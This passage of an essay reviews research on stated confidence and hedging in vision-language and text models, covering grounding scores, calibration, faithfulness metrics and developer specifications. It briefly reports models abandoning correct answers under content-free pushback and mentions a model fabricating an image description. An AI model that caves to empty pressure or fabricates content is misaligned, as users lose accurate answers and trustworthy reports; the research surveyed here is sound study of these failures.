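In one test, they replaced the description, the reasoning or the answer with alternatives and compared the probabilities that the model gave to the confidence scores from 0 to 10. They measured the difference by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap, and counted anything up to 0.1 as nearly unchanged:

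| Part replaced | Nearly unchanged, original model | Nearly unchanged, after VL-Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Visual description | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

For visual descriptions in the 8-billion-parameter versions, the gap was much smaller (64–73% before and 70–79% after).

For the replacement descriptions in the first row, Yang and colleagues had another model describe the picture differently while staying consistent with the image and keeping the same final answer. A careful reader should be about equally confident after reading two accurate descriptions. The first row may therefore be less damaging than it looks, and the original model's larger changes in confidence may be the fault, because they show sensitivity to wording. The answer swaps are also ambiguous, since two wrong answers deserve equally low confidence.

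The divergence also doesn't account for how far apart the scores are. A model that switched from always stating 9 to always stating 8 would get the maximum divergence of 1, the same as one that switched from always stating 9 to always stating 0.

In another test, Yang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to some or all of its reasoning. Confidence fell modestly as they hid up to 75% of the tokens, then rose when they hid all of them. They conclude that the models don't meaningfully consult their reasoning, but the drop when only part was hidden suggests that the text has some influence. A text with three-quarters of its tokens missing may look like faulty reasoning, whereas a model with no reasoning to read can still judge the answer from the question and the picture.

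The researchers also looked for phrases such as "wait" and "let me recheck", which appeared in 22.5% of the original model's responses and 57.2% of the trained model's. Holding the final answer fixed, they measured confidence just before each phrase and again after the sentence that followed. Confidence changed by at most 0.02 in 78.5% of cases for the original model and 49.0% for the trained one, and it did not systematically decrease in either model.

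Confidence need not fall after such a phrase, because a recheck can confirm an answer or correct a mistake. A better test would compare the accuracy of responses with the same stated confidence. If answers given at 90% were right less often when the reasoning contained hesitation, the model's stated confidence would not fully reflect a useful sign of error.

### What the grounding scores measure

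Yang and colleagues turn the hiding test into a number, the self version of their trajectory-grounding score ("trajectory" is their term for the description, reasoning and answer). They calculate the average of the stated scores, weighted by their probabilities, once with the reasoning visible and once with it hidden:

$$G_{\text{self}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\bar c_{\text{visible}}-\bar c_{\text{hidden}}\big]$$

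They interpret a positive score as evidence that the model relies on its reasoning, and a score near zero as evidence that it doesn't. A second version, $G_{\text{pair}}$, is the average drop in confidence when one part of a good trajectory is replaced by a copy with a single error. These are the averages over ten benchmarks:

| Model | $G_{\text{self}}$ | $G_{\text{pair}}$ | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
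| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.043 | 0.059 | 0.432 |
| After VL-Calibration | −0.012 | 0.053 | 0.116 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.079 | 0.084 | 0.402 |
| After VL-Calibration | −0.018 | 0.065 | 0.081 |

The −0.012 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

A perfectly calibrated model would have a $G_{\text{self}}$ of zero, even if it made excellent use of its reasoning. Suppose a model is right half the time and states 50% confidence for every answer when its reasoning is hidden. When the reasoning is visible, it states 80% for half its answers and 20% for the other half, and both figures match its accuracy on those answers. Its AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.8, but its average confidence is 50% in both conditions, so $G_{\text{self}}=0$. The original models' positive scores show only that seeing their reasoning made them more confident on average, which is no advantage in an overconfident model.

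$G_{\text{pair}}$ is better evidence because we know which way confidence should move. All four values are clearly above zero, so confidence does respond to errors, but only by 5 to 8 percentage points. The errors are subtle. The visual ones, such as a wrong number or color, changed a median of 1.6% of the words, and a separate model shown both versions identified the faulty one in only about three-quarters of pairs.

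Two of the three kinds of error, faulty descriptions and faulty reasoning, still end in the right answer. If confidence is meant to estimate whether the answer is right, a model that can verify the answer from the picture has little reason to lower its confidence, so a small drop may be appropriate.

That defense doesn't work for VL-Calibration's visual score, which is supposed to rate the description itself. Yang and colleagues found that this score responded only weakly to visual errors, which is their strongest evidence against the method. Xiao and colleagues did find, in 1,000 responses checked by hand, that visual confidence was lower on those marked as visually wrong. The score may therefore help a user decide whether to take a better photograph, but a high score doesn't mean that the model has checked each detail in its description.

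### Confidence without the written reasoning

A vision-language model that ignores its written reasoning when it states its confidence could still have self-knowledge, because it can use the picture, the question and its answer. The large drop after Xiao and colleagues removed the images shows that the picture matters. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that text models automatically evaluate an answer from its tokens, store the evaluation just after the answer, and retrieve it when they have to state a number. This evaluation contains more information than token probability. If vision-language models work similarly, they could judge their answers well without rereading the reasoning that led to them.

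The wording of the answer doesn't determine confidence either. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi et al., 2026) showed that internal confidence signals can change enough to rank wrong answers above right ones while every answer stays unchanged. Its main results concern token probability and probes, not stated confidence.

Yang and colleagues raise the more serious possibility that a model learns only how often it succeeds at each level of difficulty. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes what a model can estimate before reasoning, $P(\text{right}\mid\text{question})$, from what it can estimate afterward, $P(\text{right}\mid\text{question, reasoning, answer})$. The second probability may differ between two answers to the same question. A model that always reported the first could be perfectly calibrated and have a high AUROC on a mix of easy and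 hard questions, but it would give right and wrong answers to the same question equal confidence.

Researchers could test this by sampling many answers to each question and calculating AUROC only from pairs of answers to the same question. Cui and colleagues train on such pairs but don't report this measure. In a related check, Damani and colleagues added up a model's average confidence in each of its different answers to a question. The total should be at most 100% when only one answer can be right. After the Brier training, the totals clustered around 100% on HotpotQA but exceeded it on other question sets, so the model was still too confident in answers that contradicted each other.

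## Whether a stated doubt can be trusted as testimony

Most of these training methods treat stated confidence as a number that should match accuracy. *Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that this is a category error. It treats "I'm 95% sure" as a witness's report, which listeners should judge by the witness's reasons and by whether the witness revises it when given contrary evidence.

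### A test with 30 pictures

The paper includes a small test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 30 image-classification questions. Some versions of the questions weakened the visual evidence by adding noise or hiding part of the picture. Others left the picture unchanged and challenged the model in words, or applied "empty pressure", which pushes the model to reconsider without giving it a reason. Sonnet 4.6 gave specific visual reasons for its answers, but when the picture was mildly degraded, its stated confidence stayed near the maximum even as the evidence it cited grew weaker.

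High confidence about a slightly damaged picture isn't always a mistake. A witness can reasonably say that the light was poor but the vehicle was clearly a bus, and light fog barely affected the accuracy of the small models that Fauzan and Surya tested. The paper does report that Sonnet 4.6 was overconfident overall. But with 30 pictures, a single error changes accuracy by more than three percentage points, so the test can't measure a small gap between confidence and accuracy. Its main contribution is comparing the model's stated confidence with the reasons given for it. Yang, Han and colleagues found a similar weakness on a larger scale: planting errors in a model's own reasoning lowered its confidence by only 5 to 8 points.

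### The argument and the main reply

The argument has four premises:

1. Calibration is the right standard for signals that work like measurements, such as token probabilities.
2. Confidence stated in words is testimony, which is a speech act and not a measurement.
3. Testimony has to answer to reasons and to defeaters, which are facts that undermine a claim or the grounds for it.
4. A vision-language model's testimony about a picture is perceptual, so it deserves trust only as far as the model perceived what it reports.

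The paper concludes that calibration can't establish whether to trust stated confidence. It proposes three other standards: confidence should fall when a defeater appears, fit the strength of the stated reasons, and be coherent across picture and text.

Some evidence suggests that stated confidence is a poor measurement. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it varies with the wording of the request, although most benchmarks assume it doesn't by using a single prompt. But leading questions also distort the reports of human witnesses. Sensitivity to wording is a defect in both measurements and testimony, so it doesn't show which of the two stated confidence is.

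The claim that models give testimony at all is more controversial. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) argues that making an assertion requires an ability to transmit knowledge in a certain way, and that present-day language models lack it. If so, "I'm 95% sure" is not testimony when a model writes it. The proposed standards could still apply, because researchers don't need to decide whether a statement is testimony to check whether a model's stated confidence falls as the evidence weakens.

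The most practical reply is that a calibrated number is useful whether or not it counts as testimony. If it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, the forecast helps people decide whether to take an umbrella. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) classifies calibration and discrimination as "usefulness" properties. It treats as a separate question whether an estimate faithfully represents the model's underlying confidence, for instance by staying the same when someone rephrases the question.

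Reductionists about testimony hold that a hearer needs grounds beyond the speaker's word to believe a claim, and a record of accurate reports is an obvious one. Calibration is therefore still relevant if stated confidence is testimony, and "category error" seems too strong.

The weaker conclusion that calibration isn't enough does hold up. The model that always outputs "90%" already showed this, though AUROC would detect the problem too. Unlike either statistic, the testimonial standards let a user test a single answer by asking for reasons and challenging them. They may also help predict what happens in new conditions. When Ferdous corrected a model's confidence on clear photographs, the correction made its confidence estimates worse in severe darkness. Confidence that depended on the visual evidence would have fallen there without any correction.

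### Four conditions for an honest hedge

These arguments suggest a working definition. A hedge is honest if it meets four conditions, each of which researchers can test:

| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| It tracks reliability case by case | Compare the accuracy of hedged and plain answers to similar questions |
| It names the source of the doubt | Fix the named problem, for example with a sharper picture, and see whether the doubt goes away |
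| It shifts with evidence but not with mere pressure | Compare the effect of real damage with that of "Are you sure?" |
| Readers understand it as meant | Ask readers how likely they think the answer is, and what they would check |

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue for the first two in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. The same hedge on every answer, like the constant "90%", gives no information about any particular answer. A single confidence figure also leaves out why the model is unsure. A user told "It depends on what you meant" can clarify the question, while one told "I do not recall" can look for another source.

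The third condition requires a way to tell evidence from pressure. Bayes' rule provides one. When a user objects to an answer (call this event $E$), the odds that the answer is right should change as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid E)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{right})}{P(E\mid\text{wrong})}$$

If a user asks "Are you sure?" after every answer, the question carries no information and confidence should stay where it was. But if the user can see the original object and questions 60% of wrong answers and only 20% of right ones, a question should cut the odds that the answer is right to a third. A confidence of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, should then drop to odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. Some pushback is therefore evidence, and a fair test needs objections that clearly carry no information. LLaVA-1.5 gave up every answer on one benchmark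 when told "I don't think your answer is right", so it could not have been weighing objections in this way.

Text models have trouble with this condition too. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that their confidence was high when they received evidence for the right answer but responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence. It also fell when the evidence was irrelevant, although by Bayes' rule it shouldn't have changed. But accuracy fell as well, so part of the drop in confidence may have been justified. Tone can matter too. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a finding that models explained probabilities less often when a scenario was severe or the user sounded anxious.

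### Three answers about a blurred road sign

Suppose a passenger photographs a highway sign from a moving car and asks which exit it shows. The picture is blurred, and a model could hedge in three ways:

| Answer | Tracks reliability? | Names the source? | Shifts with evidence? | What the reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Exit 28. I can make mistakes when reading images." | No, it comes with every picture | No | No | Very little |
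| "Exit 28. I'm 70% sure." | Perhaps | No | Perhaps | Weigh the risk, without knowing what to check |
| "The number starts with 2, but the last digit could be 3 or 8." | Perhaps | Yes | Perhaps | Check the last digit, or rule out one of the two exits |

A single answer can't settle the entries marked "perhaps". That takes tests on many pictures.

The percentage looks more precise than the third answer, but it can leave the reader with more uncertainty. Take the first digit as known, and suppose the model considers 8 to be 70% likely and spreads the other 30% evenly over the nine remaining digits. The uncertainty about the last digit is then

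$$-0.7\log_2 0.7-0.3\log_2\tfrac{0.3}{9}\approx 0.36+1.47=1.83\text{ bits}$$

Two equally likely digits leave only 1 bit of uncertainty, even though the model's confidence in its best guess is lower, at 50%. The third answer is also easier to combine with what the passenger knows. If the map shows no exit 23, the answer must be 28. A passenger given only the percentage who learns that there is no exit 28 would not know which number to try next.

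A specific doubt can still be false. People often confuse 3 and 8, and a model might have learned to say "3 or 8" about any blurred digit. To test this, researchers could collect 100 signs that drew this reply and check the true digits. Almost all should be 3s or 8s, and neither should be rare. If 95 were 8s, the reply would exaggerate the doubt, and if many were 6s, it would misdescribe it. A model might also express no doubt about a blurred digit. If the vision encoder has already turned a blurred 8 into something like a sharp 3, the model has no grounds for offering an alternative.

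### Whether the wording matches internal confidence

Most research on hedging has asked the narrower question of whether a model's wording matches its internal confidence. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed that a model equally likely to give either of two contradictory answers should hedge whichever one it gives. They found that the models of the time did this poorly.

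Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, extended the test to 16 models and ten sets of questions. A response contains $N$ claims. For each, a judge model rates how decisive the wording is, $d_n$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the internal confidence $c_n$ reflects how well 20 further sampled responses support the claim. The faithfulness of the response is

$$F=1-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}|d_n-c_n|$$

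"Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961" makes two claims. If the model is certain of the first and states it plainly, but has a confidence of 0.9 in the second and words it with a decisiveness of 0.5, the gaps between confidence and decisiveness are 0 and 0.4, so $F=1-(0+0.4)/2=0.8$. The overall score weights every level of confidence equally, so a model that is usually sure can't score well just by always sounding sure.

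Without special instructions, the models averaged 0.36 to 0.54. The best of several requests to express uncertainty raised the range to 0.50 to 0.62. The researchers then had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write system prompts that tell a model it is good at sensing its own uncertainty and give examples of hedging language. On one set of questions, these prompts raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75. Human annotators preferred the resulting answers to those from a simple request in 83% of comparisons.

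These scores need a baseline. A model that always sounds certain gets $1-\int_0^1|1-c|\,dc=0.5$, close to what the unprompted models scored. A model that words every claim with a decisiveness of 0.5 gets

$$1-\int_0^1|0.5-c|\,dc=0.75$$

A model that hedged every answer halfway would thus match GPT-4o-mini's improved score, even though its hedges wouldn't help the reader tell its answers apart. The improvement may be real, but we can't tell from the score. Before the special prompts, average decisiveness had little relation to average confidence across the question sets in 14 of the 16 models, with rank correlations between −0.22 and 0.23.

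The study also found that methods for matching confidence to accuracy make wording less faithful, but this result is uncertain too. Two such methods lowered scores to between 0.10 and 0.29. For answers that make a single claim, the score can't fall below 0.2 if all ten confidence bins contain answers, so some bins were probably empty. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* that the score can then depend on how researchers treat the empty bins.

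A model might also use hedging words consistently but in its own way, for example by writing "perhaps" whenever it is fairly confident. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) allows for this by calculating the average internal confidence behind each hedging phrase in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The averages differed little between phrases, with a standard deviation of 16% of the mean for GPT-5 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the models' confidence usually ranged over nearly the whole scale.

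The ranking of the phrases looked stable across question sets, but in most of the models re-examined this came largely from the contrast between hedged and plain sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the plain sentences, the average rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A reader can therefore learn much less from whether a model writes "probably" or "possibly" than from whether it hedges at all. The MetaFaith-style prompt moved the phrases even closer together. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, their spread fell from 22% to 15% of the mean, which fits the suspicion that the prompt makes models hedge more without making their hedges more discriminating.

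Gani and colleagues compared the ordinary chat version of Qwen2.5-7B with a version trained on long reasoning texts. On a set of graduate-level questions, the decisiveness of the wording fell from 0.96 in the chat version to 0.58 in the reasoning version, while one measure of internal confidence stayed above 0.9. By the faithfulness standard, the reasoning version did worse, because its wording was more hesitant than its internal confidence warranted. But the hesitant wording could be more useful to a reader. Another small reasoning model in the study got only 40% of these questions right, and if Qwen did no better, the hesitant wording better reflected how often its answers were correct.

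The result also depends on what counts as internal confidence. Across the reasoning texts, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with a measure based on token probabilities but at only 0.10 with one based on resampling. A hedge can't match a model's internal confidence in general if different measures of that confidence give different results.

Yona, Geva and Matias accept that a model with faithful wording will still state some errors without a hedge. If the model is internally sure of a wrong answer, they call the result an honest mistake, which only better knowledge can correct. This is a reasonable way to assign blame, but a driver who relies on the answer still takes the wrong exit. Faithful wording meets the first condition only to the extent that the model's internal confidence tracks its reliability.

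### How readers take a hedge

People don't agree on what hedging words mean. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) therefore represents the meaning of a phrase as a distribution over probabilities and not as one number. Suppose readers' interpretations of "probably" follow a Beta distribution with parameters 7 and 3. The average is 70%, and the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{7+3+1}}\approx 0.14$$

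One reader may then take the word to mean 56% and another 84%. If acting on the answer makes sense only above 75%, only the second reader will act on it. A model can't prevent this just by using the word with perfect consistency.

Small changes in phrasing also matter. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal versions such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker, statistically insignificant effects. Readers evidently respond to a hedge as if someone were speaking, whether or not philosophers would count it as an assertion.

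Too little hedging also harms readers, as *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports. Developers may still worry that users prefer decisive answers. Yona, Geva and Matias reply that a model can hedge one date or one line of code and state the rest plainly. In the sign example, "The last digit could be 3 or 8" hedges only that digit.

### What developers ask of their models

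Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents on how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude (January 2026) includes calibration as part of honesty. Claude should base its uncertainty on evidence and sound reasoning, admit when it doesn't know, and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. The constitution also lists needless caveats as a fault. Its honesty rules apply to sincere assertions, not to role-play or other performances a user has requested.

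OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, says a model should express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, change what the user does, and more readily when the stakes are high. The model can use a hedging phrase or directly address what it is unsure about, and should explain why where appropriate. It should use ordinary language by default and give percentages if the user asks for them.

Anthropic's wording is closer to the faithfulness standard because it concerns whether Claude conveys the confidence it has, though the appeal to evidence goes beyond that standard. OpenAI's wording is closer to the second and fourth conditions. Both would count against the blanket disclaimer about the road sign. A bare percentage would go against OpenAI's default unless the passenger had asked for one.

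The first version of the Model Spec, from May 2024, also ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Suppose these score 1, 0.8, 0, −0.2 and −1, and the answer has probability $p$ of being right. A hedged answer then scores $0.8p-0.2(1-p)=p-0.2$ on average, and a confident one scores $p-(1-p)=2p-1$. To get the highest average score, the model should decline when $p$ is below 20%, hedge between 20% and 80%, and answer plainly above 80%.

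### Can a learned habit be honest?

Models can learn to hedge from examples. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sampled a model's own answers, added hedges according to how much those answers varied, and fine-tuned the model on the result. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* doesn't require the model to learn to hedge, because a separate process sets the hedging language from a confidence signal after the model has answered. Neither method requires introspection in Lindsey's sense, where a model represents its own state and reports on it.

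One view is that such a hedge can be honest. Yona, Geva and Matias count a model's "I am uncertain" as faithful if the model tends to give conflicting answers, and a well-trained habit can meet that standard. People also say "I think" without first examining their thoughts. A physician who has learned to order a second test whenever a shadow on a scan has a certain shape helps the patient, whether or not the physician can describe the doubt. A reader likewise needs a hedge to appear when the answer is unreliable.

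The opposing view is that saying "I'm not sure" is honest only if the speaker says it because they are unsure. A model might instead learn to hedge whenever a question contains a rare name, a shortcut that Yona, Geva and Matias warn about. It would then express doubt about an obscure person even when its answer was right, and no doubt about a famous person even when its answer was wrong. Similarly, if Claude Mythos 5 had always added a warning to its image descriptions, its warning about the image it fabricated would have been right only by luck.

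A model trained to say "I don't know" about a fact may also keep saying it after later training supplies that fact. Its stated confidence need not match the signal it should reflect. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites a finding by Miao and Ungar that models encode calibration and stated confidence along directions at right angles to each other, so either could change without the other.

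An experiment could distinguish a shortcut from an assessment by changing how reliable a model is without changing the surface features of the question. For example, researchers could teach a model the facts about one of two equally obscure people. If its hedging depends on what it knows, it should then stop hedging about that person but continue hedging about the other. For road signs, they could use two pictures with the same overall blur, one with a smudge over the last digit and one with the same smudge over the empty margin. A model that reacts only to blur would hedge about both.

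If the hedge passes the test, it depends on what specifically makes the answer unreliable, and it is reasonable to call it the model's own doubt even if nobody can show introspection in the stricter sense. If it fails, it may still be useful, as a light meter is, under the conditions where someone has tested it. Any honesty would then be the developers', provided they told users what triggers the warning.
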